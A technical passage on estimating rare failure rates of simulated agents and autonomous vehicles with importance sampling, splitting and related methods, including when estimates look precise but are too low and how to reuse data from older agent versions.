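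### How many runs does a mismatch require?

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in general, the tester needs roughly exp(L) runs, where L is the KL divergence of the failure distribution from the proposal. L is the average of log(w/p) over failures drawn from the failure distribution, where w is a run's weight and p is the failure probability. If t is large compared with the typical spread of log w among those failures, exp(L + t) runs are enough and exp(L − t) are too few.

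With plain Monte Carlo, every weight is 1, so L is log(1/p) and exp(L) is 1/p, as expected. With the ideal push in the gust example, L is 1.5 and exp(L) is 4.5. The estimate only starts to become reliable at exp(L) samples, so a relative error of 10% takes many more.

The faulty vertical gusts add ε²/2 to L at every step, which multiplies the required number of runs by exp(0.005T) and the variance by exp(0.01T), the square of that factor. At 2,000 steps, exp(L) is about 100,000, the same as for plain Monte Carlo, but the variance is 28,000 times larger. The two measures differ because the variance includes enormous weights that rarely occur. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider variance a poor measure of accuracy in such cases, since an estimate can be close to the truth with high probability and still have a huge variance.

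The faulty adversary is still worse than plain Monte Carlo. Among true failures at 2,000 steps, log w has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a failure just one standard deviation above the mean of log w has about 90 times the typical weight. A tester needs hundreds of millions of runs for the estimate to include nearly all failures.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. The condition uses the weight of a failure drawn at random from the failure distribution, divided by p. The estimate converges to the true value if and only if the number of runs becomes large compared with this ratio for all but a vanishing share of failures. This means that no ordinary failure may make up a noticeable part of the total by itself.

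Pushing in the wrong direction also increases the number of runs required. If c is the cosine of the angle between the adversary's push and the correct one, the best push along the wrong direction adds m²(1 − c²)/2 to L, where m is the average distance of the failures along the correct direction. In the gust example, m is 4.48, so a cosine of 0.9 multiplies the required runs by about 7, and a cosine of 0.5 by about 1,800. This increase is larger for rarer failures because m is larger. The correct direction is also harder to find when there are many variables, since two random directions among 1,000 variables are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.03.

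The divergence can stay small even over a long run. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider random paths from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner, moving only up or right. The target distribution is uniform over these paths. Under the proposal, a fair coin toss decides each step until the path hits an edge, after which only one route remains. For a grid 1,000 squares wide, the path has 2,000 steps, but exp(L) is only about 14. The two distributions are nearly the same at most steps, and the required sample size grows with the square root of the path's length instead of exponentially.

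### Efficiency as failures become rarer

Theorists usually judge a rare-event method by how its error behaves as p approaches zero. A method has *bounded relative error* if the relative variance per run stays below a fixed number however small p becomes. A weaker standard, *logarithmic efficiency*, allows the relative variance to grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/p. Formally, the logarithm of the relative second moment, divided by log(1/p), must go to zero. For plain Monte Carlo this ratio is 1.

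Swapping the two probabilities in the earlier chain of states, so that the agent goes up with probability 0.9, gives bounded relative error. The relative variance is about 0.125, and it stays almost unchanged when the chain is extended from five states to twenty-one, although the failure probability falls from 10⁻³ to below 10⁻¹⁸. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin's method for repairable machines also has bounded relative error.

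The constant push in the gust example is logarithmically efficient but narrowly misses the stronger standard of bounded relative error, because its relative second moment grows in proportion to the distance to the limit, which is roughly √(2 log(1/p)).

| Failure probability | Relative variance with the best-placed limit push | Runs for 10% relative error | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 | 480 | 10⁷ |
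| 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 | 690 | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.2 | 920 | 10¹⁷ |

Idealised splitting is also logarithmically efficient, since its relative variance grows only with log(1/p).

Pushing towards the most likely failure does not guarantee either standard. For example, a second failure limit on the left, 20% further away than the one on the right, accounts for only 1.5% of failures. But with a rightward push, these rare leftward failures have such large weights that the relative variance is about 10¹⁷. A mixture of a rightward and a leftward push restores logarithmic efficiency.

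Variance-based standards can also rule out a proposal that works. Beh and colleagues analyse the normal distribution that best matches the failures in both mean and variance. As the gust limit moves outwards, the L of this proposal approaches 0.42, so the estimate converges however slowly the number of runs grows, even though its variance is infinite for the reason Lorek and colleagues gave. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough runs for it to work too.

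An estimator can meet either standard and still have a large error in long runs. With T fixed at 2,000, the faulty vertical gusts multiply the second moment by 5 × 10⁸ at every p. A constant factor does not affect logarithmic efficiency, so the adversary meets that standard even though it is useless at p = 10⁻⁵. A tester therefore has to check separately how the error changes with the length of the run.

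### The curse of horizon in reinforcement learning

*Off-policy evaluation* in reinforcement learning has a closely related problem. It estimates how well a new policy would perform from records of an old one, weighting each record by the product of the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities at each step. The variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which is called the *curse of horizon*. Researchers have developed several remedies, some of which testers can use.

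One way to reduce the error is to drop ratios that cannot affect the result. The reward at step 10 does not depend on actions at step 11, so its weight needs only the first ten ratios. For a failure that ends the run, such as a collision, the tester can stop multiplying ratios at the collision. If failure depends on the final state, as in the gust example, the tester cannot drop any ratios, but can still return the disturbances to the nominal model as soon as the outcome is certain, which makes all later ratios equal to 1.

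A more powerful remedy replaces the product with a single ratio, the probability of being in a given state under one policy divided by its probability under the other. In the gust example, the tester could weight each run by the ratio of the two densities of the final sideways sum. The vertical gusts would then drop out of the weight, and the factor of exp(0.01T) would disappear.

This works because the final sum determines failure. If crossing the limit at any time counted as failure, the state would also need to record whether the aircraft had already crossed it. If failure depends on the whole path, the state has to include the whole path, and the single ratio becomes the original product again. Few simulators let the tester calculate the state densities, so the tester would usually have to learn the ratio from data. An error in the learned ratio then biases the estimate, which the exact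 product never does.

*Doubly robust* estimators start from a prediction of the outcome, which here would be a learned failure value function V, and use the weighted runs only to correct the prediction's errors. The estimate remains unbiased even if the prediction is poor, and a good prediction makes its variance small. The method applies to failures of any kind, but V is hard to learn when failures are rare.

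Capping large weights also limits the variance, but it can only lower the estimated failure rate, so it can make the agent seem safer than it is.

Unlike researchers in off-policy evaluation, who have to work with whatever policy produced the records, a tester can choose the proposal and keep it identical to the nominal model wherever no change is needed.

### Methods that avoid long products

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that when the divergence is too large for the available runs, the alternative to adding runs is to reduce it by moving towards the target in stages. Splitting and the ladders of distributions described earlier do this.

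Splitting draws every disturbance from the nominal model, so irrelevant gusts don't increase its error. In the idealised theory, its relative variance depends on p and the number of initial runs, but not on T or the number of variables. At p = 10⁻⁵, adaptive splitting takes about 14,000 runs, including partial reruns, to reach a relative error of 10%. Beyond about 320 steps, it therefore needs fewer runs than the adversary with the faulty vertical gusts.

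The error stays independent of T only if the score ranks states by their chance of failure. With more disturbance variables, a simple score is more likely to put harmless and dangerous states at the same level, which can bring back the large errors described earlier.

Some Markov chains also avoid this growth. The pCN move works as well with a thousand gusts as with twenty, but such chains produce similar samples. With a step size of 0.5, an accepted move keeps 87% of each old disturbance, and the tester accepts about a quarter of the moves, averaged over all failures. Halving the similarity to the starting run therefore takes roughly 20 simulations. That number does not depend on T, but it would increase for rarer failures because the tester would accept fewer moves. Li and Wang give this similarity as a reason for using importance sampling instead of Markov chains at every level.

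### Changing only a few directions

If failure depends on a few combinations of disturbances, the tester can fit the proposal in those combinations and keep the nominal model for the rest. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (El Masri, Morio and Simatos, 2020) adjusts the proposal's covariance only along the line through the average failing sample. In the gust example, that line corresponds to the sum of the gusts. With 200 gusts, the tester fits one variance instead of 20,100 covariance entries. The method takes no more simulations than the ordinary cross-entropy method and was much more accurate in the paper's high-dimensional tests. The mean still has one entry per variable, so its errors can still accumulate.

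*Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) chooses the directions differently. It finds the most likely failure, uses first and second derivatives at that point to identify the few directions that matter most, and applies the cross-entropy method only within them. Finding these directions requires a simulator that can provide derivatives.

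Both methods work well when failures depend on the same combinations of disturbances in every run, but less well when the dangerous moment varies between runs. For example, in the F-16 test of Delecki and colleagues, the error in the roll angle mattered just before the aircraft pulled up. A fixed set of directions cannot account for changes in the timing of that moment.

Their state-dependent method, SPAIS, had an average error of 9% in that test, which had 1,200 variables. For 50,000 runs, that error corresponds to a relative variance of around 640 per run. If mistakes in the means caused all of this variance, they could average no more than about 0.07 standard deviations per variable, since exp(1,200 × 0.07²) is already close to 400. Such accuracy is possible partly because Delecki and colleagues first trained the network to reproduce the nominal model, so it started without any mismatch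 and had to learn only the necessary changes.

### Changing only the critical steps

Most moments on a motorway are not dangerous, whatever the nearby drivers do. Feng and colleagues (2021) therefore left almost every manoeuvre unchanged, which kept nearly all the ratios in the weight at exactly 1. They call this design the *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*.

Every second, the simulator evaluates 33 possible manoeuvres for each surrounding vehicle: 31 levels of acceleration and a lane change to either side. A manoeuvre's *criticality* is its nominal probability multiplied by the estimated chance that it will lead to a crash with the tested car. If no vehicle has a criticality above a set threshold, they all drive normally. Otherwise, the vehicle with the highest total criticality draws its manoeuvre from a mixture of the nominal distribution and one proportional to criticality.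 The second distribution approximates the ideal adversary.

The tested car's behaviour is unknown in advance, so Feng and colleagues calculated crash probabilities for a *surrogate model*, a simple stand-in that uses standard car-following and lane-changing equations. Learning the values for car-following took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

A 400-metre test included about 90 manoeuvres by nearby vehicles, and the adversary changed only one or two of them. With an equal mixture, the importance weight is at most 4 after two changes, but the limit would have been 2⁹⁰ if the adversary had changed all 90. Testing the more cautious of the two policies to the required precision took 19 hours on 500 processor cores with normal traffic, and a little over three minutes with adversarial traffic.

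This design relies on crashes involving few vehicles. Feng and colleagues cite US figures for 2018 in which one- and two-vehicle crashes accounted for 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries. The method allows one adversarial vehicle at a time, although different vehicles can take that role in turn. If a crash requires three drivers to make unusual moves in the same second, the method would still produce it mostly by chance.

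### Learning when to intervene

The 2021 method calculated its probabilities with hand-built approximations for combinations of simple situations. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to set the probability that the most critical vehicle makes its adversarial manoeuvre. A criticality calculation still selects the vehicle and the manoeuvre.

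The network's reward is zero for a safe run. For a crash, it is minus the product of two importance weights, one for the network being trained and one for the adversary that produced the run. The expected reward is minus the estimator's second moment, so maximising it minimises the estimator's variance.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails on this task because crashes are too rare and most of the steps before them did not affect the outcome. *Dense* reinforcement learning removes every step at which no available manoeuvre would change the chance of a crash and joins up the remaining steps. Feng, Sun and colleagues prove that this leaves the average training signal unchanged and cannot increase its variance. If the signal is equally noisy at the steps kept and the steps removed, which is plausible early in training, the variance falls in proportion to the share of steps kept. In a preliminary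 task where the only aim was to cause crashes, the network learned after 99.3% of the steps were removed, while the same algorithm trained on every step made no progress.

Training runs must come from a source other than the network being trained. Since the reward is never positive, a network that trains on its own runs can improve its score by avoiding crashes that have large weights, and those crashes then no longer appear in its training data. When this was tried, the crash frequency rose during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Collecting all training data with a fixed adversary that makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time solved the problem.

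They then varied the length of the test on a three-lane motorway. The required precision was a 90% confidence interval of 30% either way.

| Distance per test | Steps skipped in training | Tests, normal traffic | Tests, adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 99.70% | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 2 km | 99.81% | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 km | 99.74% | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
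| 25 km | 99.76% | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

A longer drive has more chances to end in a crash, so the number of tests falls with distance and p is not fixed as it is in the gust example. Total distance is therefore a fairer comparison. Normal traffic takes roughly 40 million kilometres in every row. Adversarial traffic takes about 18,000 kilometres with 400-metre tests and 45,000 with 25-kilometre tests. Making each test more than sixty times longer increased the required driving by a factor of about 2.6, which is far from exponential growth. Some growth is expected, because a longer drive contains more critical moments even if their share of all steps stays the same.

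As a check, the researchers compared their crash rates by type and severity with those from 234 million ordinary tests, each covering 400 metres of a two-lane road. The rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. However, the ordinary tests contained only about 37 crashes, or 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, so even the overall rate has a relative error of about 16%.

They also drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan, with simulated vehicles added to what it perceived. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 and 117 tests. Normal traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million, more than 100,000 times as many. These figures are not comparable with those from the simulations, because the researchers used a simplified traffic model on the tracks. The full model would still have required around 10,000 laps. The track estimates are therefore crash rates in the simplified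 traffic. In both the simulations and the track tests, the random disturbances were the movements of other vehicles, and weather and other conditions did not vary.

### Dangerous steps that the adversary overlooks

The support condition still holds when the method leaves a step alone, because the nominal model can produce every failure. But if the method wrongly classifies some dangerous steps as harmless, the failures that follow from them occur only about as often as in normal operation. Each of these failures has a weight of about 1 or more, while the other failures have tiny weights.

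If these overlooked failures have total probability p_m, they add at least about p_m/p² to the relative variance per run. Plain Monte Carlo's relative variance is about 1/p, so the speed-up cannot exceed p/p_m. An adversary that overlooks a tenth of the failure probability is at most ten times faster than plain Monte Carlo, and a true speed-up of 2,000 requires overlooking less than 1/2,000 of the failure probability.

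Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, deliberately produced this failure in a test where a car overtakes two others over 20 seconds. The test has more than 1,400 dimensions by their count, but about 1,000 of these are positions and speeds, and the adversary could change only the remaining 400 or so, which are accelerations. When they tested one driving policy with an adversary built from a more cautious surrogate, the estimate did not converge to the crash rate found in normal traffic. The surrogate avoided situations in which the tested car crashed, so the adversary treated those situations as harmless.

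Combining three surrogates with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles fixed the problem for all three policies tested. With equal shares of each surrogate, testing was 27 to 36 times faster than in normal traffic. Adjusting the shares to the policy under test took 35,000 to 49,000 further tests and raised the speed-up to 43 to 46 times.

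## How can an estimate look precise and still be far too low?

The aircraft with two limits fails if the sum of the gusts ends above 19.07 or below −19.07, so p is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The tester knows only about the rightward failures and adds 0.954 to every gust, as before. About half of 1,000 runs fail, and the tester reports a failure rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 7%. The true rate is twice as high, about 14 standard errors away.

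Under the proposal, the final sum divided by √20 is a normal variable z with mean a = 4.265 and standard deviation 1. A leftward failure requires z to fall below −a, which is 8.53 standard deviations below the mean. The probability of such a failure is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸, so at 47 seconds a run, the first leftward failure would take about 200 billion years on average.

The true variance includes these failures. By the same steps as in the one-sided calculation, the leftward failures add

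∫ exp(−az + a²/2) φ(z) dz, taken over z below −a

to the mean squared score, where φ is the standard normal density. Completing the square turns the integrand into exp(a²) times a normal density centred on −a. Half of that density lies below −a, so the integral is exp(a²)/2, or about 4 × 10⁷. Dividing by p² gives a relative variance of about 10¹⁷ per run, compared with 50,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

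The tester followed a standard method, pushing towards the most likely failure. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, showed that this method can produce a variance that shrinks more slowly than plain Monte Carlo's, grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite. In their examples the event can happen in more than one way, and their improved estimators give explicit weight to the less likely ways. In the gust example, the variance, exp(a²)/2, grows as the limits move outwards and p shrinks.

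*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for a normal variable with two limits, the second k times as far from zero as the first. For any k below 3, the estimate's relative variance grows exponentially as failures become rarer. But with a moderate number of runs, the estimate settles on the probability of crossing the first limit alone, and the observed error stays small.

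The missing mode may even be the larger one. If the left limit is 80% as far away as the right one, p is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. A tester who pushes right still reports 10⁻⁵, which is 33 times too low, with a 7% standard error.

### Why the estimator is still unbiased

In the symmetric example, a leftward failure has an average weight of about 1.4 × 10¹² and a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the proposal. The product is about 10⁻⁵, which is the missing half, so the average over all possible experiments is correct.

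With 1,000 runs per experiment, only about one experiment in 140 trillion would contain a leftward failure. That experiment would estimate the failure probability at 700 million or more, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Nearly all the others would give estimates of about half the true rate.

Choi and Glynn (2025) explain in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that an estimator with too few runs gives the probability of a smaller event, made up of the failures that the proposal can reach with that many runs. This event can only expand as the number of runs grows, so the estimate starts too low and rises towards p.

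### Why the usual diagnostics mislead

The error bar is calculated from the spread of the observed weights, and all the observed failures are rightward, so it doesn't account for failures in other directions. More runs shrink the error bar without correcting the estimate. After 100,000 runs, the reported standard error is 0.7%, and the true rate is about 140 standard errors above the estimate.

Many testers also calculate the *effective sample size*, which estimates how many equally weighted samples a weighted sample is worth:

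effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Over all runs, including safe ones, the weights average 1 and their squares average exp(a²). For a large number of runs N, the effective sample size is therefore about N × exp(−a²), or one effective sample for every 80 million runs. Yet in the one-sided example, this proposal needs only 480 runs for a 10% relative error. Its effective sample size is low because it rarely draws ordinary safe runs, which don't matter for the failure rate. Plain Monte Carlo needs 10 million runs for the same error, even though it has the highest possible effective sample size, since every weight is 1.

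Calculating the effective sample size from only the failing runs fixes that problem, but the resulting number measures almost the same thing as the error bar. The table compares the diagnostics for 1,000 runs.

| Case | Effective sample size, all runs (large-N formula) | Effective sample size, failing runs (typical) | Reported relative error | True relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit, push of 0.954 | 0.00001 | 170 | 7% | 7% |
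| Two limits, push of 0.954 | 0.00001 | 170 | 7% | about 10⁹% |
| One limit, plain Monte Carlo | 1,000 | no failures | none | 1,000% |

No diagnostic in the table can distinguish the first case from the second, because the tester sees the same runs and the same weights in both. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to guide training, but warn that observed weights cannot show that the proposal covers failures nobody has observed. In their example, the proposal concentrates on one side of the failure region. Most batches contain no failures from the other side, so the measured spread of the weights is far below the true spread.

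### When a missed mode does little harm

An estimator with a huge variance can still give a good estimate. In the earlier case, the left limit is 20% further away and leftward failures make up 1.5% of the total. With a rightward push, random error exceeds 1.5% until about 20,000 runs, so the missing leftward failures hardly matter until then. The error then stays at 1.5% until runs start to reach the left limit, which takes about 3 × 10²⁰ runs. Choi and Glynn find the same plateau in this case. They argue that which of two estimators is better depends on the accuracy required and the computation available, as well as on their variances.

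Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, suggest judging an estimator by the chance that its estimate is close to p after a realistic number of runs. They prove, under standard assumptions about how the probabilities shrink, that a proposal needs to cover only the most likely failure, or each of the most likely failures if several tie.

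In a repeat of one of Glasserman and Wang's examples, a sum of random terms could be too high or too low. The neglected side held 0.8% of the probability with 10 terms and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of it with 100 terms. Ignoring that side made almost no difference to estimates from 10,000 samples.

The hardest test added random noise to the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and estimated how often a small neural network misclassified it. Finding the first 100 *dominating points*, each the most likely failure in its own part of the failure region, took a week. Proposal distributions built from 1, 20 or 40 of these points gave nearly identical estimates. These estimates also agreed with plain Monte Carlo at the stronger noise levels, where misclassifications were common enough to measure with 10 million runs.

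These results hold only if the missed modes are minor. In the symmetric gust example, the two modes contribute equally, so the theorem requires a proposal that covers both. The tester therefore has to know how much the missed modes contribute, but can't learn this from runs that use a one-sided proposal. Bai and colleagues recommend the usual criteria whenever a tester can find all the dominating points.

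### Checks that can reveal a missed mode

Plain Monte Carlo runs alongside the main test do not depend on the proposal, so they can reveal any kind of missed failure mode if it is probable enough. In the example with the nearer left limit, 10,000 plain runs have an 84% chance of producing at least two failures, which would happen only 0.5% of the time if the reported rate of 10⁻⁵ were right. If the estimate misses only half of the true failure rate, a similar chance of detecting the error at the 5% significance level requires about a million plain runs, which would produce 20 failures on average where the estimate predicts 10.

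Mixing nominal runs into the proposal caps the weights, but it doesn't find the missing mode any faster. If a tenth of the runs in the symmetric example are nominal, the relative variance falls from 10¹⁷ to about 250,000. But 1,000 runs still have only a 0.1% chance of containing a leftward failure, so the estimate is usually still 10⁻⁵. Choi and Glynn likewise conclude that adding plain Monte Carlo helps only with very large samples. The mixture of rightward and leftward pushes described earlier needs only 480 runs, but the tester has to know about both modes first.

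Independent restarts can find failure modes that the first search missed. The tester has to repeat the whole search from new starting points, because repeating only the final runs with the same proposal doesn't help. If each search is equally likely to settle on the left or the right, ten searches have a 99.8% chance of finding both. All ten estimates will still be close to 10⁻⁵, whichever side each search found, so their agreement is misleading and the tester has to compare the failures themselves. Restarts can also miss modes that are hard to find. If each search has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a mode, all ten will miss it about 60% of the time.

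Another check is to test the whole procedure with a definition of failure loose enough for plain Monte Carlo to measure the rate. If the gust limits are set so that 1% of runs fail, a one-sided proposal gives an estimate of about 0.5%, and 10,000 plain runs are enough to reveal the error. This check can miss a failure mode that matters only at the real limit. Suppose a sensor fault with a probability of 10⁻⁵ always causes a crash. It accounts for only 0.1% of failures when 1% of runs fail, but for half of them at the real limit, where ordinary gusts also cause failures at a rate of 10⁻⁵.

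Reference cases with known failure rates test the method rather than the particular agent. Yang and colleagues repeat each estimate many times and record how close, in orders of magnitude, 95% of the repeats come to the true rate. They prefer this to the mean squared error because that measure is dominated by rare, very large errors, which a limited number of repeats can miss. Good results show that the method can work on similar problems, but a new agent may have a failure mode that the reference cases lack.

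Two different methods may miss different modes. In the symmetric example, multilevel splitting that scores each run by how far its sum is from zero would usually keep runs on both sides and give an estimate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The difference between this and the importance sampling estimate would alert the tester to a problem.

Different methods can all give estimates that are too low, as Arief and colleagues found in a problem with two random inputs and two dominating points. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian gave estimates about 50% too low while reporting a relative error below 5% in most settings. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. A cross-entropy proposal with two Gaussians worked well.

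Arief and colleagues then simulated a car following another whose driver makes 15 random changes in acceleration over a minute. Single-Gaussian cross-entropy and splitting both gave stable estimates, but two methods that covered more of the failure region gave higher ones. They took this as evidence that the first two methods had underestimated the failure rate. Since leaving out a mode usually lowers an estimate, the highest of several stable estimates deserves more attention than their average.

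### Learning a region that contains every failure

None of these checks guarantees that the reported rate is not too low. Deep-PrAE, a method from Arief and colleagues, aims for an upper bound on the failure rate instead of an exact estimate. It relies on *orthogonal monotonicity*, the assumption that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme will still cause one.

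It follows that if a run is safe, every run with milder disturbances is safe too. Each safe run therefore rules out a whole box of disturbances, from zero up to the values in that run. Everything outside the boxes forms a region that must contain all the failures, including those in modes that nobody has found. The method estimates the probability of this region in two stages:

1. Run the simulator on disturbances from any search method and label each run as safe or failed. Train a neural network to separate the two, then lower its threshold for predicting failure until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes.
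2. Use optimisation to find every dominating point of the region that the network classifies as failing. Sample from a mixture of Gaussians centred on those points and estimate the region's nominal probability by importance sampling.

The second stage needs no further simulation, because the network determines which samples count. Importance sampling is reliable here because the tester knows the region's exact shape and can find all its dominating points. Arief and colleagues prove that the estimate is unlikely to fall more than a chosen percentage below p, and that the number of samples this requires grows only polynomially in log(1/p).

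The network simplifies the region. The boxes alone also give a valid bound, but in the car-following test their jagged boundary had 5,644 dominating points, compared with 42 for the network's region. On the problem with two inputs, the bound from the boxes was up to 100 times looser.

The assumptions are hard to satisfy. In the two-sided gust example, monotonicity holds on each side for the final sum but not for the individual gusts, because a strong gust to the right can cancel a drift to the left. Arief and colleagues describe the car-following test as only close to monotone, so its bounds have no strict guarantee. The original method also requires Gaussian disturbances. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends it to other light-tailed distributions.

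The bound may also be too loose to be useful. The theorem on its looseness includes a term that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of first-stage runs and d is the number of disturbance variables. With 15 variables, halving that term takes about 33,000 times as many runs.

### Bounds from capped weights

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* obtains an upper bound without assuming anything about the shape of the failure region. It checks a set of starting conditions that a simplified model has classified as safe. A defensive mixture caps every weight at W, which is 1 divided by the share of nominal runs. An *empirical Bernstein inequality*, a bound on the error of an average that uses the observed variance, then gives

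p ≤ estimate + √(2v ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

with probability at least 1 − β, where v is the observed variance of the weighted scores. The last term allows for failures that have not appeared, and it depends on the largest possible weight instead of the largest observed one.

In the symmetric gust example, with a tenth of the runs nominal and β = 5%, the bound after 1,000 runs is about 0.086, which is correct but too loose to be useful. If no leftward failure has appeared, the bound falls to the true rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ only after about 8.6 million runs. By then we would expect about nine leftward failures among the 860,000 nominal runs, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.02%.

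Bai and colleagues use a similar inequality, but their cap is the largest weight that a failure in the covered modes can have. For the rightward push, this cap is about 10⁻⁴ instead of 10. After 1,000 runs, their 95% interval is about 0.7 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The interval is valid for the aircraft with one limit but wrong for the aircraft with two, because their theorem assumes that the uncovered modes are negligible.

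Certifying a very small failure rate with a guaranteed upper bound takes many runs. If half of the N runs are nominal and none fails, the bound is about 17/N, compared with 3/N from the rule of three for plain runs. Importance sampling can do better when the set contains enough failures to measure. In one test from the certification study, the safe starting conditions were calculated for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², but the simulated car braked at only 3 m/s². The gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for a standard bound from plain runs.

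The guarantee holds only if the runs are independent and the tester can compute probability densities under both the nominal model and the proposal. The nominal starting conditions must also lie within the set under test. The tester must fix the proposal and the number of runs before the final runs begin, as with the adaptive methods described earlier.

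## Can cheap simulators and older versions of the agent save test runs?

When a tester starts measuring an agent's failure rate, the developers usually already have runs of earlier versions, training logs, and results from faster, cruder simulators. The tester can use these records to see where failures are likely and shape the proposal accordingly. The tester still has to run the new agent in the full simulator to find out whether it fails on a given list of disturbances. If the proposal satisfies the support condition, misleading records raise the variance of the estimate but don't bias it.

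In the gust example, suppose an earlier controller already failed when the sum of the gusts passed 13.8, which happens once in a thousand runs. A log of 100,000 plain runs of that controller contains about 100 failures, and the average gust in those failures is about 0.75. If the tester adds 0.75 to every gust when testing the new controller, about 880 runs give a relative error of 10%. Adding the best possible amount would take 480 runs, and plain Monte Carlo would take 10 million.

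### Reweighting old runs

Old runs can sometimes count directly towards the new estimate. If the policy chooses its actions at random and the tester knows the probabilities, the tester can reweight the runs using off-policy evaluation, described earlier. The curse of horizon applies here too. Suppose the old policy brakes with probability 0.5 at each decision and the new one with probability 0.6. If these decisions don't affect the outcome, each multiplies the second moment by 1.04, which compounds to a factor of 2.2 after 20 decisions and about 2,550 after 200. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) adds that the action probabilities may be unavailable or ill-defined for a complete self-driving system.

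The weights don't work at all with deterministic policies. If the new version would have acted differently at any step of an old run, that run has probability zero under the new policy. The log contains no runs in which the new version departs from the old one, so the support condition fails and the estimate omits every failure that would occur in such runs.

Part of the log is still usable if the simulator is repeatable. The tester can feed the recorded observations to the new version and compare its actions with the recorded ones. If they match at every step, the recorded outcome also holds for the new version. Otherwise, the tester reruns the same disturbances with the new version. An update that changes the actions in 2% of 100,000 runs then requires 2,000 new runs. Dropping the changed runs instead of rerunning them would leave the update's effect out of the estimate.

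### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues introduced an early and influential way to reuse old versions of the agent, and tested it on a simulated racing car and the humanoid mentioned earlier. The car drives on a randomly shaped track and fails if it hits a wall. The humanoid starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls. The tester chooses only the starting condition x (the track or the pose) and does not control later randomness.

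The finished humanoid fell too rarely to learn from, since even its whole training took fewer than 300,000 runs. Versions from earlier in training fell much more often. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on those training runs to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions. This took no extra runs. With U(x) as the predicted failure probability of the finished agent, the test works as follows:

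1. Draw a starting condition from the nominal model.
2. Accept it with probability √U(x), and otherwise draw again. This is called *rejection sampling*.
3. Run the agent from the accepted start.
4. If it fails, give the run a weight of c/√U(x), where c is the average of √U over a large number of nominal starts.

Steps 1 and 2 need no simulation, so testers can reject thousands of starts for each one they simulate. The proposal depends only on the relative values of U, so a predictor that is ten times too high everywhere, as one trained on weaker agents might be, leads to the same proposal.

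| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, plain Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate p within a factor of 3, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate p within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. Measuring the failure rate saved much less than finding a failure, because an estimate has to cover all the dangerous starts and a search needs only one. For the humanoid, measuring the rate saved a factor of 34, compared with more than 3,000 for finding a failure.

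Uesato and colleagues argue that the estimates could not have been this reliable if the proposal had badly undersampled any kind of failure. But an estimator could miss half of the failure probability and still be within a factor of three of the true value.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Plain Monte Carlo had produced no failures in 36 of them by the end of the test, so it could not rank those versions. Using the predictor-based estimates, they found a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the latest version would have been a poor choice.

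### Why the square root?

Accepting starts with probability equal to the square root of U(x) is better than using U(x) itself, because the tester doesn't control what happens after the start. This differs from the ideal adversary described earlier, which changes probabilities in proportion to the chance of failure.

Let V(x) be the true chance of failure from start x, p(x) its nominal probability and q(x) its probability under the proposal. A run from x scores p(x)/q(x) with probability V(x) and zero otherwise, so the mean squared score is

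Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)]² × V(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)√V(x)/q(x)]²

The right-hand side is the average, under the proposal, of a squared quantity, so it is at least the square of that quantity's average, which is [Σ p(x)√V(x)]². The two are equal only if the quantity is the same for every start, so the best q(x) is proportional to p(x)√V(x).

If q(x) is proportional to p(x)V(x) instead, and every start has some chance of failure, the mean squared score is exactly p, the failure probability. This is the same as for plain Monte Carlo, so learning V gains nothing. Suppose 1% of starts are risky and fail with probability 0.01, while the rest fail with probability 0.00001.

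| Starts drawn in proportion to | Share of risky starts | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) (plain Monte Carlo) | 1% | 910,000 |
| p(x)√V(x) | 24% | 141,000 |
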